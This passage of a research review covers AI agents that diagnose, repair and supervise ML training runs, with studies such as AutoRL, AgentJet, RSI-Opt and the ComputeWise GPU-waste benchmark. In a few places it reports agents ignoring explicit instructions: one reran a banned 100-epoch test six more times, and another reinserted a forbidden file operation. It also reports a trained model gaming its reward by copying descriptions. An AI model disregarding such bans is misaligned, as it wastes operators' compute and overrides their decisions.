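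Cui and colleagues tested whether it helps to have different roles discuss failures before editing the harness. With this discussion, 45.45% of the changes merely worked around a weakness of the particular model, compared with 75.61% without it. These percentages match counts as small as 5 of 11 and 31 of 41, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. In training code, the equivalent mistake would be a change that rescues one run but leaves the bug in place, such as skipping the batch on which the run failed.

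*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to training jobs, because its agents edited the training code of several kinds of model. Some agents saw only the task score after each edit. Others, continuing from the same point with the same budget, also saw measurements of two behaviours that tend to conflict, such as fitting the strongest frequencies in a fluid flow and fitting the weaker ones. With these measurements, the share of edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%.

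In three searches on the fluid-flow model, the extra measurements lowered the final error from 0.0382 to 0.0344 in one but barely changed it in the other two (0.0445 to 0.0442 and 0.0399 to 0.0398). When the agent had the measurements from the start, it concentrated on one kind of fix and explored less. A detailed failure report may likewise lead the agent to fix the fault it describes instead of looking for a better design.

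None of these experiments compares a structured report with the raw log on the same failed training runs, so the case for the fields in the table rests on reasoning and on results from related problems. Researchers could test the report directly by taking programs with planted bugs, such as those in BuggyMLE, giving half the agents the log and half the report, and counting successful first repairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, they would need about 40 failures in each group if the success rates were 70% and 40%, and nearly 400 if the rates were 60% and 50%.

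Amazon found that passing reports from one model to another can be unreliable. In an early version of the slower system, one model reviewed each training script and described its bugs for another model to fix. The reviewer once returned malformed JSON (a standard format for structured data) 14 times in a row. The team replaced this arrangement with a single Code Fixer, which corrects the script itself before the job starts. On first use it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than ten hours. This removes the handoff between models, but a simpler fix would have been to use ordinary code to reject a malformed report the first time it arrived.

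### Small edits and rewrites

A targeted revision changes only the part of the code or recipe that the report identifies. Its main advantage is that when the score moves after a single change, either that change or noise is responsible. Making five changes at once leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations to separate. When the model in *LLMZero* tightened five settings at once on the music task, the score fell, and it was impossible to tell from the result which setting caused the drop.

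Small edits also add fewer bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that rewriting a function has a 3% chance of adding a bug. Rewriting twenty functions then has a 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46% chance of adding at least one. Some of those bugs will raise no error, so a dry run won't catch them.

But an agent that makes only small edits can spend weeks polishing a bad design. The slower Amazon system shows this. Its score was how often a book that a customer bought next appeared among six recommendations:

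| Setup | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, after four weeks of tuning | 3.79% |
| Agent that changes settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent that rewrites the training script | 4.17% |
| The same agent with the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and a Criticizer | 6.90% |

The harness calls a model named the Criticizer only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. The Criticizer writes two to five sentences suggesting a different direction, and the main agent writes the code. After five experiments that combined the same compressed features in new ways, the Criticizer described the problem as one of "input representation" and suggested using data on which books customers buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

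Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that these stages ran in sequence, so the later ones also benefited from what the agent had already found. No agent continued without the Criticizer for comparison. The 6.90% comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%. The table is therefore good evidence that letting the agent rewrite the code helped overall, but weak evidence of how much each component contributed.

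A rewrite also needs more attempts than a small edit, because a new design starts with new bugs and untuned settings. If the harness discards it after one poor score, large changes are unlikely to survive. AutoSOTA requires a structural change whenever the last three experiments changed only settings. If the result doesn't beat the best so far, the agent gets up to five more experiments to debug it before the harness restores the old version. The final agent in Srikanth and colleagues' search follows a milder rule. Every five steps, it continues from its best program under a different strategy.

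The suspected cause should decide whether the agent edits the existing code or starts a new design. A bug in otherwise working code calls for a small edit. If the code is correct and the idea has had a fair test, there is nothing to repair, and the agent should start a new design from the incumbent. For cases in between, it helps to limit the number of repair attempts. ADP-MA allows three local fixes by default and can also revise the whole plan. Three may be too many when each run takes 9 to 19 hours.

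### Bugs that come back

A failure report can't prevent a repeated bug if the next agent never reads it. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often bugs recur by running AIDE with GPT-5-mini on nine tabular prediction tasks, ten times each, for two hours per run. Of the programs it wrote, 46% hit a bug that an earlier program in the same run had hit. In one run, the agent's first program used an outdated option of LightGBM, a library for decision trees. The agent went on to write 74 programs, only two of which worked.

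One remedy is to shorten each crash record to the error type, a brief signature and the approach that caused the crash. A registry shared by all branches stores these records and any fixes that later worked. The harness adds the resulting list of banned patterns and known fixes to every prompt. Fixed rules also end a branch after a timeout or an empty log.

| | AIDE | With the shared registry |
|---|---|---|
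| Programs that hit a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Bugs fixed at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts per fix | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid result | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

These effects are large, but several changes were made together, so the results don't show how much the format of the records contributed. More than memory seems to have been involved, because 69% of runs with the registry had a valid result from the first program, compared with 3% without it. A registry that starts empty can't help the first program, so it may have held entries from the start, or the agent may have had extra chances to repair its code within a step. The 46% is also based on the number of programs, not computing time, and a program that crashes early uses little computing time.

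The record has to include the reason for a failure. In the same study, another agent, ML-Master, recorded that a tuning method had crashed but not why, and it kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

An agent may repeat a known failure even when it has a clear written warning. The instructions for Amazon's faster system stated that training for 100 epochs causes overfitting and told the agent not to test it again. The agent tested it at least six more times across several runs, each time on the grounds that the circumstances had changed. On the slower system, the main agent put a forbidden file operation back into its code six times within four experiments. About five experiments on that system repeated known failures. Each took 9 to 19 hours, for a total of about 45 to 95 hours on several GPUs.

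A harness can enforce such bans in code. It could search every script for the forbidden operation and refuse to launch a job with 100 epochs. This works well for facts about the environment, such as an option the installed library version doesn't accept. Facts about recipes need more care, because the agent's excuse is sometimes true. Training for 100 epochs might overfit a small dataset but work well on one ten times larger. Each entry should therefore include the conditions of the failure, such as the dataset, model size and library versions. The harness can then allow a new test if the agent names the condition that has changed and the run's settings confirm it.

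Memory can also store procedures that worked. Li and colleagues' AgentFix reduces each error message to a standard signature, looks up earlier repairs for it, and must try a known procedure before it improvises. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a system of agents that improves large recommendation models and writes its experience into a playbook for each model. Major fixes per experiment fell from 4.0 to 0.5 over 31 experiments. There was no comparison group, so some of that drop could have other causes, such as fixes to the shared code that would have helped an agent without a playbook.

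## How can a run be repaired without losing its progress?

If a fault appears on the tenth day of training, correcting the code and restarting from the beginning wastes ten days. An agent can avoid this with a hot update, which changes the run while it continues, or a cold resumption, which stops the run, changes it and resumes from a checkpoint. AutoRL, the system that Tang and colleagues built to supervise reinforcement learning, uses both.

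### What each method keeps

Tang and colleagues describe a run by its model parameters θ, its runtime state z and its current settings c. The runtime state includes the optimizer's running averages and the position in the training data. A change δ to the settings or code then has these effects:

before: (θ, z, c)

after a hot update: (θ, z, c + δ)

after a cold resumption from checkpoint b: (θ_b, z_b, c + δ)

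where c + δ means the current settings with the change applied. A cold resumption takes the parameters and runtime state from the checkpoint, but not the settings, because the old settings may have caused the trouble. *AI Training Manager* follows the same rule when it rolls a job back. The search in *LLMZero* keeps less when it branches from a checkpoint, since it loads only the model weights and resets the optimizer and data position.

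A hot update can change only what the running program can reread. AutoRL's trainer reads a control file between training steps. The file can change the KL penalty, the loss function, the training grader, and how the trainer converts rewards into credit for each answer. Changes to the data loader or other training code need a cold resumption, and the harness rejects a hot update that edits any file except the control file.

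Each control file must list every override that should stay active. If an agent raises the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.01 and later submits a file containing only a new entropy setting, the KL coefficient will go back to 0 without any error message.

A hot update costs almost no training time. A cold resumption costs

GPUs × (hours of downtime + hours of training since the checkpoint)

If the agent plans the stop, it can save a checkpoint first and lose no work, but it can't do this before an unexpected crash. In the 14.7-day run on 224 GPUs, a plain restart took about 40 minutes, or 150 GPU-hours. The run saved a checkpoint after every step, but each step took about four hours, so losing one completed step wasted another 900 GPU-hours.

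Reversing a hot update restores the old setting but doesn't undo what the model learned in the meantime. If an agent sets the entropy coefficient too high for 20 steps, the parameters still reflect those 20 steps after it lowers the coefficient again. Going back to a checkpoint from before the change would remove the effect, but the run would have to repeat the steps since that checkpoint.

### From a signal to a change

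AutoRL divides the work among eight agents. Four Perceptors watch the run, three Proposers look for improvements, and an Orchestrator makes the decisions. A change goes through these stages:

1. The Perceptors separately follow the training numbers, the rollouts, the evaluation scores, and the job's speed and failures. Fixed rules catch clear faults, such as a NaN or a set number of evaluations without a new best score. A Perceptor that raises a signal must name the run, the steps and the files that support it.
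2. The harness collects the Perceptors' reports and freezes them, so all the Proposers start from the same evidence. Training continues.
3. The Proposers diagnose the problem independently. The Tuner considers adjustments to existing settings, the Innovator considers new mechanisms, and the Reviewer looks for bugs and counterexamples. Each proposal must state the suspected cause, the exact change, its expected effect and how to reverse it.
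4. The Proposers criticise, revise and merge the proposals. They can test code and replay stored answers on a CPU, without taking GPUs from the run.
5. They rank the surviving proposals, and the top two go to a vote.
6. The Orchestrator approves, defers or rejects the winner, or requests more evidence.
7. If the Orchestrator approves the change, it applies it and confirms that the running program is using it. The Perceptors then watch the effects, and the Orchestrator can reverse the change.

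A proposed code change for a Qwen3-4B run shows what the CPU checks can catch. The change removed a penalty for answers that hit the length limit, but the Reviewer noticed that it would also skip a separate repetition penalty if it couldn't find a certain helper function. The Tuner corrected this before the change took effect at step 154. Tang and colleagues later tested both versions on a repetitive answer whose score should have dropped from 1.0 to 0.3. The original version returned 1.0, and the corrected version returned 0.3.

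The ranking uses Borda scores. With three proposals, each Proposer gives three points to its favourite, two to the next and one to the last. In this invented example, B and A go to the vote:

| Proposal | Tuner | Innovator | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

C drops out even though the Innovator ranked it first. The method favours proposals that all three find acceptable. This is sensible when a bad proposal could damage the run, but it may eliminate unusual ideas.

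Most discussions led to no change. In the main Qwen3-4B run, 168 discussions produced 131 initial proposals and 51 joint recommendations. The Orchestrator approved 28, deferred 21 and rejected two, and 20 changes reached training. It rejected one unanimous recommendation because the run was still improving.

If agents confirm that a change has taken effect, they avoid drawing conclusions about a change that never happened. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent's new diagnostics twice arrived too late for the program to use them, then worked on the third attempt.

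### Repairing a recipe and leaving a plateau

In the flawed mathematics run from the first section, with a simple grader and no KL penalty, accuracy fell from 65.53% to 56.05% by step 64. The run that AutoRL supervised started from the same model and reached 73.16%. Tang and colleagues list six of its changes, all of them hot updates:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 | read multiple-choice and multi-part answers correctly |
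| 6 | split compound reference answers, and accept several values in any order |
| 10 | read more mathematical notation, including degree signs |
| 22 | set the KL coefficient to 0.001 |
| 27 | raise the KL coefficient to 0.01 |
| 38 | handle spaces and units correctly |

Another experiment began with a recipe that worked but stopped improving. AutoRL left the Qwen3-4B run unchanged for the first 100 steps. It then corrected how the grader matched multiple-choice answers, and over the next 30 steps it raised the entropy coefficient from 0 to 0.003 and added a small penalty for wrong answers that looped. At step 135, accuracy passed 29.74%, the best score from the plateau. AutoRL then corrected two reference answers, raised the entropy coefficient again and refined the grader.

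Accuracy peaked at 41.58% at step 180, while a run with the unchanged recipe never exceeded 31.32%. At step 190, the last step compared, the scores were 37.89% and 30.26%.

### Eleven failures in 14.7 days

The 14.7-day run trained LongCat-Flash-Lite to fix software issues. It failed 11 times: seven with NaNs, three because of a worker or communication fault, and one because of mismatched number formats. The model's pass@1, the share of test tasks it solved in one attempt, rose from 52.29% to a peak of 65.13% at step 55 and was 63.20% at the last measurement, at step 75.

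Seven of the 11 recoveries were plain restarts from a checkpoint, which ordinary code can also do. In the other four, the agents moved the job in one, changed the numerical settings in two and undid part of their own repair in the last.

That last recovery followed the sixth NaN failure. The agents had lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and switched two parts of the model to 32-bit numbers. One of these was the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. This change gave one part of the program numbers in a format it couldn't use, and the job crashed about four hours after it resumed. The agents undid only the residual stream change and resumed from the same checkpoint.

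The faulty repair wasted almost six hours, or about 1,300 GPU-hours. A CPU check can easily miss a fault like this if the code runs differently on a GPU. Running one training update on stored rollouts would probably have exposed it much sooner.

The other numerical changes seem to have helped. Six NaN failures occurred in the first 23 steps and only one in the remaining 56. That is a large drop, but it doesn't prove the changes worked, because an unstable run may stabilize on its own.

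The 11 recoveries took 14 hours, or 4% of the run. Repeating at least seven completed steps took about twice as long. The rise in pass@1 shows that the model kept learning despite the interruptions, but there was no comparison run without AutoRL. With a script that only restarted the job, the run might have reached a similar score or kept hitting NaNs.

### A general agent and a weaker supervisor

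Tang and colleagues also gave the Qwen3-4B job to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Codex used the same model as AutoRL's agents, GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate run, AutoRL used a weaker model, GLM-5.2. Two of the runs went on for longer, but the comparison covers only the first 273 training steps of each, including any it repeated after returning to an earlier checkpoint:

| | AutoRL with GPT-6.1 Sol | AutoRL with GLM-5.2 | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol |
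|---|---|---|---|
| Different steps reached | 273 | 193 | 151 |
| Steps repeated | 0 | 80 | 122 |
| Best accuracy | 41.58% | 32.89% | 32.11% |
| Average of last five scores | 39.37% | 30.68% | 29.16% |

Codex spent 44.7% of these steps repeating earlier ones because it went back to older checkpoints four times. Cold resumption alone doesn't explain the repetition, since AutoRL also used it for three changes. AutoRL repeated no steps because it saved a checkpoint before each stop.

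Over the same 273 steps, AutoRL with GPT-6.1 Sol made 20 changes and reversed four, while Codex made six and reversed three. Tang and colleagues take AutoRL's lower reversal rate as a sign of better review, but if both systems had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 17% of the time. AutoRL also had special tools and hot updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much its division into eight roles contributed.

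With GLM-5.2, AutoRL's best score was only 0.8 percentage points above Codex's, or three more correct answers out of 380. It was also close to the unchanged recipe's 31.32%. In this experiment, the choice of supervising model mattered more than AutoRL's structure.

Even with the stronger model, AutoRL adopted no new learning method. Only three of its 131 proposals would have changed the learning rule, by selecting or weighting gradients differently. One failed local checks. The other two required a restart, and the Proposers preferred entropy adjustments. Tang and colleagues conclude that current agents are good at refining a recipe but struggle to invent a fundamentally better one. Three proposals are too few to support that conclusion. If each had the same chance of adoption as an average proposal, about 20/131, none of the three would be adopted (111/131)³ ≈ 61% of the time.

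### How much of the gain came from the grader?

The accuracy scores are noisy because each one comes from 190 problems with two answers per problem. If the 380 answers were independent, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Two answers to the same problem tend to agree, so the standard error could be as high as 3.6 points.

Comparing peak scores favours the run with more evaluations, because it has more chances of a lucky score. AutoRL scored its main run every five steps, while the unchanged run had a score only every ten. If accuracy had been flat in both runs, the extra evaluations would have raised AutoRL's expected peak by about one point at most, so they explain little of the ten-point gap. Comparing the scores at step 190 is still fairer, and the gap there is 7.6 points. The 17-point gap in the flawed-recipe experiment is also too large for noisy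 evaluations to explain.

The bigger weakness is that Tang and colleagues report only one run per condition, and they didn't measure how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. *AI Training Manager* is stronger on this point, with three random seeds per condition. Its agent may choose only from a fixed list of settings, and the harness limits how much each can change at once. When a robot arm was being trained to reach targets, the agent raised the rate of safe successes from 0.413 to 0.705 with an overly cautious recipe and from 0.121 to 0.764 with an overly aggressive one. But the researchers had made both recipes bad on purpose, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

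Tang and colleagues also compared the final Qwen3-4B models on nine benchmarks, and AutoRL's model beat the unchanged recipe's on all of them. The 190 monitoring problems came from four of these benchmarks, so choosing a checkpoint by its monitoring score would favour that checkpoint on those four. The best evidence therefore comes from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems not used for monitoring, where AutoRL's model scored 36.75% and the unchanged recipe's scored 27.00%. AutoRL's model led by only one to three points on the general-knowledge and coding benchmarks.

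The improvement over the unchanged recipe therefore looks real for this pair of runs, but much of it may have come from correcting the grader. Ten of the 20 changes in the main run corrected grading or training data, as did four of the six listed for the flawed recipe. A separate, fixed grader scored the evaluation, so these changes didn't make it easier, but the unchanged runs had to keep training with the faulty grader.

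The two weaker Qwen3-4B runs also point to the grader. AutoRL with GLM-5.2 made six entropy changes and Codex made three, yet neither got far above the unchanged recipe. GLM-5.2 had concentrated on optimization and reward shaping, and Codex had proposed no fixes to how the grader read answers. The run that did correct these faults was the one that improved. (GLM-5.2 can find such faults, since it also supervised the flawed-recipe run.)

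A direct test would be to train from the first step with the corrected grader and all other settings unchanged. If that run matched AutoRL, AutoRL's main contribution would have been finding bugs that a careful check before launch could also have found.

### AgentJet: replacing code around a running trainer

AutoRL's hot updates can change only what its control file exposes. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows more changes by splitting a reinforcement-learning job into separate programs. A server on the GPUs holds the model, the optimizer state and the collected samples. Clients, which need no GPU, run the tasks and compute the rewards, contacting the server as if it were an ordinary model service.

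An agent can stop a client, edit its prompts, tools or reward code, and reconnect it within seconds. Fu and colleagues estimate that a full restart would take five to ten minutes. If one client crashes, the samples already on the server survive. Changing the server's own training code still requires a restart, from the beginning or from a checkpoint.

In one AgentJet experiment, the model learned to play a word game in which players describe a secret word. Its average reward rose from 0.73 to 0.96 in 39 steps, mostly because the players were copying each other's descriptions. AgentJet has no built-in safeguard against this, and the researchers found it by reading the games. They added a check for repeated descriptions and reconnected the client without restarting the server.

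With the new check, the reward started at about −0.10 and rose to about 0.90. The reward now measured something different, so the low starting point doesn't mean the repair made the model worse. After a change to the grader or reward, an agent needs a fixed evaluation, such as AutoRL's, to judge the repair, because rewards from before and after the change aren't comparable.

Samples collected under the old reward can also be misleading. If a change makes them invalid, AgentJet's instructions call for a full restart, which takes minutes.

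### RSI-Opt: rewriting the optimizer during a run

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the optimizer during a run, a change that required a restart in AgentJet. Training pauses 20 times per run so that the agent can read the losses and its own diagnostics. At each pause, the agent may write a new update rule, which the harness tries for a short period and rolls back if the program raises an exception. A similar trial might have caught AutoRL's number-format fault early. But the trial won't catch a rule that runs without errors and trains the model badly, so the agent has to notice that in the losses at the next pause.

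Bai and colleagues had already built a similar system, called OPAL, in which training can continue while the agent generates its answer. This made runs 1% to 14% longer than normal, compared with 30% to 339% when training waited for the agent. But the run may have changed by the time the answer arrives, so *AI Training Manager* discards late answers and rechecks whether a change is still allowed.

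RSI-Opt adds a memory of written advice and tested optimizer code that carries over between runs. After each round of training, another agent revises this memory for later agents to use. Lu and colleagues developed its contents on three tasks and tested them on six others.

They also tested whether the later changes in a run help. In one version, they kept the agent's first change and allowed no more. The scores below, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, show how many standard deviations each version was above the original recipe. The standard deviation is that of the original recipe's results across five random seeds.

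| Agent | Three development tasks | Three new machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, first change only | 10.72 | 6.35 |
| No guidance, 20 decisions | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| With guidance, first change only | 14.56 | 6.82 |
| With guidance, 20 decisions | 14.33 | 8.23 |

The first change was enough on the development tasks, but later decisions added 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations on the new tasks. An agent may therefore do best to choose a good recipe early on familiar jobs and keep adjusting on unfamiliar ones. The evidence is limited because all the jobs were short and used a single GPU, and the full agents were tested with only three seeds.

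The guidance itself helped less on new tasks. On the three new machine-learning tasks, the full agent using Opus did slightly worse with the guidance than without it. The guidance helped GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 more, perhaps because their first choices were weaker.

Supervision can also make results less predictable. On a task with some wrong labels, the original recipe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across seeds. When GPT-5.5 changed the optimizer without guidance, the standard deviation was 7.1 points and the average accuracy was slightly lower. If AutoRL's results vary as much, a single run could be far from typical.

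### Can one change get the credit?

The effect of a change is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, starting from the same state. A single run shows only one of these outcomes, so if the score rises after a change, it may have been about to rise anyway, or an earlier change may only now be taking effect.

When a run includes several changes, no one can tell from the curves alone how much each one affected the results. In the plateau run, accuracy rose from 29.21% at step 130 to 32.89% at step 135, soon after AutoRL raised the entropy coefficient at step 129. That is 14 more correct answers out of 380, which could be noise. The grader fix from step 101 and the looping penalty from step 111 were also still affecting training. In the 14.7-day run, AutoRL also changed the set of training tasks several times, from more than 700 at the start to 271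 at the end.

The most direct solution is to branch the run. The harness copies a checkpoint, trains one copy with the change and one without, and repeats this with several seeds. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses branches that normally differ by one change, and tests unclear results further. People approve every launch. Branching gives cleaner evidence than AutoRL's stacked changes but needs more GPU time. In the 14.7-day run, ten extra steps in a single branch would have taken about 9,000 GPU-hours.

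A cheaper test alternates two settings within one run. In one of Bai and colleagues' image-generation runs, the agent trained with the learning rate at 1.5 times its original value, then at 2 times, then at 1.5 times again. This A-B-A test corrects for the usual slowdown in progress. If the three periods are equally long, the estimated effect is

effect = progress in B − (progress in first A + progress in second A) / 2

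Suppose the loss falls by 0.030, 0.028 and 0.020 in periods A, B and A. B looks worse than the first A, but the average of the two A periods is 0.025, so B made 0.003 more progress than expected. Bai and colleagues' agent at first judged that the higher rate was no better, but adopted it after the full test.

The test works only if changing a setting has a quick effect that fades when the agent changes it back. Learning rates only partly meet this condition. Lowering the rate often makes the loss drop at once without improving the final result, and RSI-Opt's guidance warns agents not to mistake that drop for lasting progress. A grader fix is even less suitable, because the model keeps what it learned from the corrected rewards.

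A recurring fault also makes it possible to test a repair. Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into a training run without telling the agent. The first two lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent then wrote and tuned a filter for batches with unusually high losses. The third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth didn't lower it, while the comparison runs lost 28 to 76 points each time. This is good evidence that the filter worked. In most of their other experiments, Bai and colleagues ran each condition once, and they warn that the curves don't isolate the effect of any single edit.

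*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests its own changes as it supervises a training job. The agent changes the job's rewards, settings and simulated users while the job is running. In one run, it repeated changes, reversed them and tested them in combination. Testing combinations is useful because two changes that each help alone can still interfere with each other.

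To test whether AutoRL's 20 changes work as a fixed schedule, the harness could replay them at the same steps with a new random seed and no agents. A replay that scored as well as the original would show that they do, whereas much worse scores across several seeds would show that their value depends on responding to a particular run. The Qwen3-4B job used only eight GPUs, so repeating it would take far less compute than repeating the 14.7-day run.

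## How much GPU time do agents waste, and what reduces it?

A job can train without a fault and still waste its GPUs if the agent would have reached the same answer without its result. The first section mentioned an agent that held four GPUs for 19.0 hours while choosing among nine optimizers. It chose correctly, but a careful engineer could have reached the same answer in 4.0 hours. The example comes from *ComputeWise*, a benchmark that Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce released in November 2026 to measure how well research agents use GPUs.

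### A simulated GPU that replays real runs

Testing agents on real GPUs is expensive, since one attempt can hold four of them for most of a day. The researchers therefore built a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs:

1. The agent's script starts as an ordinary process and loads its data on the CPU.
2. When the script reaches its GPU work, a modified version of PyTorch looks for a recorded run with the same script, arguments and settings.
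3. If it finds one, it replays that run at the original pace. An eight-hour job takes eight hours and returns the losses and scores of the original.
4. If the agent has edited the script so that no record matches, the work runs on the CPU or the simulator refuses it.

The recordings fix the right answer to each task in advance, so agents that answer correctly differ only in how long they take. The benchmark's measure, called the reading, is

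reading = time until the agent gives a supported answer / time a careful schedule takes on the same GPUs

A supported answer is correct and backed by the evidence the task requires. Idle hours count the same as busy hours, because the GPUs stay reserved until the agent answers.

Three of the nine tasks ask for a complete table of results, so the agent needs every job. (For these, the clock stops when the last job ends.) The other six state a decision rule, and an early result can make later jobs unnecessary. Four tasks use evaluations of language models, mostly with methods that compress the key-value cache, the model's stored record of earlier tokens. The right-hand columns show where the GPU time went when agents had no help:

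| Task | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours needed | Needed work | Unneeded work | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 40 cache evaluations, listed in the brief | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| The same table, without the list | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Table of 38 evaluations, on eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Which cache methods score within 2 points of the uncompressed model? | 36.1 | 9.0 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
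| Which of five optimizer setups is fast enough and has a lower loss? | 27.8 | 20.8 | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| The same question, with other recordings | 27.8 | 20.8 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Which of nine optimizers passes a test of speed and loss? | 70.6 | 15.4 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Which of three optimizers has the lowest loss, at 95% confidence? | 31.6 | 15.3 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Which of seven data filters keeps enough text and gives the lowest loss? | 10.8 | 6.2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

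Across 148 runs by eight models, 52% of the GPU time went to needed work and 22% to unneeded work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. Among the 125 runs compared with a careful schedule, the median run took 1.44 times as long as the schedule. Of those 125 runs, 32 took at least twice as long as the schedule, including nine that took more than four times as long.

These figures don't estimate the waste in ordinary research, because the researchers chose tasks on which agents waste time. They screened 28 realistic designs. Agents failed to reach supported answers on four, and on 12 of the other 24 they wasted too little time for the design to qualify for the benchmark. People waste GPU time too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a production cluster, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss was already within 0.1% of its lowest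 value.

### Nine optimizers and fifty runs

In the nine-optimizer task, a candidate passes if it takes at most 25% longer to train than the baseline and its loss after 1,000 steps is at least 0.005 lower. The files provide five runs for each candidate and five for the baseline, or 50 in all. A log line in the first half hour shows that eight of the nine candidates can't pass. An engineer who stopped those eight at that point would finish only ten runs, five for the baseline and five for the remaining candidate.

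Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end. The GPUs were busy for 93% of the 76 GPU-hours, or about 70.7. Only 15.4 GPU-hours were needed, so the time divides into

needed work: 15.4 / 76 = 20%

unneeded work: (70.7 − 15.4) / 76 = 73%

idle: 7%

Only a fifth of the GPU time contributed to the answer, although a utilisation dashboard would have shown 93%. About $380 of the $520 in GPU costs went to runs that couldn't change the answer. The agent used $2 of tokens. Using fifty times as many to check early results would have cost about $100 and saved about $400 in GPU time.

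The agent's slowness is partly excusable because the files list five runs for every optimizer, which it could have taken as a request. But even if it had started all 50 runs and stopped each one at the deciding log line, it would have finished in 6.5 hours. The 4.0-hour schedule also benefits from knowing in advance which candidate passes. Without that knowledge, the agent's reading would be about 4.4 instead of 4.8, which is still very slow.

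Opus was not unusual, since nine of the 12 unaided runs on this task completed all 50 jobs. Across the benchmark, agents kept the GPUs at least 90% busy in 24 runs, but 16 of those runs still had a reading of 1.25 or more, which the researchers count as waste.

Lower utilisation can also be optimal. In the eight-GPU task, the 38 evaluations need 53.3 GPU-hours in total, and one of them lasts 8.1 hours. The best schedule therefore keeps the GPUs only 53.3 / (8 × 8.1) = 82% busy, while the agent that reached 93% took almost five times as long as that schedule. Utilisation is still worth recording because idle GPUs often do mean waste, but interpreting it requires knowing the purpose of each job.

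### Why reminders and a scheduler didn't help

Agents sometimes leave GPUs idle while jobs wait, but a simple fix can prevent this. In an early version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to run 14 jobs of 6 to 27 minutes on four GPUs. It divided the jobs among the GPUs in advance, in list order, so three GPUs ran out of work while jobs still waited for the fourth. Every attempt took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. Adding a sentence that asked the agent to leave no GPU idle reduced the median to 1.02 times the best schedule. A job scheduler, which starts the next job on any free GPU, reduced it to 1.08 times.

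On the nine harder tasks, the same fixes hardly changed the share of GPU time that went into needed work. These are the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5:

| Share of GPU time | No help | Reminder | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing left to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
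| Needed work | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

The reminder almost eliminated the first kind of idle time, but unneeded training runs took up nearly all the GPU time it freed. Its instruction to keep every GPU busy "until all the runs are finished" encourages an agent to launch every available run. In the nine-optimizer task, three of the six agent runs without a fix launched fewer than 50 jobs, while all 12 with either fix launched 49 or 50.

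Most of the remaining idle time came from long jobs that started late. One of the 40 cache evaluations takes 8.1 hours, so the table can't be finished until at least 8.1 hours after that job starts. The best schedule starts it immediately and takes 9.06 hours. But the brief lists it 36th, and unaided agents started it after a median of 4.0 hours, so they needed at least 12.1 hours, or 1.34 times the best schedule. With the reminder, agents started it even later, after a median of 5.6 hours, which raised the minimum to 1.51 times the best schedule. The scheduler didn't help either, because it starts jobs in the order the agent submits them.

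Task selection explains part of this result, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one Claude model still wasted GPU time despite both fixes. However, this rule excluded only two of the 12 wasteful designs, both because the reminder worked.

In another study, reminders about low hardware use lowered an agent's scores. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave an agent a single GPU and 12 hours for each of 14 Kaggle competitions. When the harness sent a message each time CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, the agent's average percentile among human competitors dropped from 58.8 to 51.1. The interruptions themselves may have caused the drop, because messages about elapsed time also lowered scores in a separate test. Removing the agent's tools for background jobs made no significant difference.

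When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5 a tool for running jobs in parallel in ResearchGym, the share of sub-tasks with valid results fell from 26.5% to 11.2%. In one run, the agent started three jobs at once, mistook their empty logs for failures and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The agent's average score, as a fraction of the published method's, fell from 0.39 to 0.13, mostly because three of the five tasks produced no valid result on their main measure. On a fourth task, it scored 0.66, compared with an average of 0.40 without the tool. The researchers seem to have run the agent with the tool only once per task. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so newer models may cope better.

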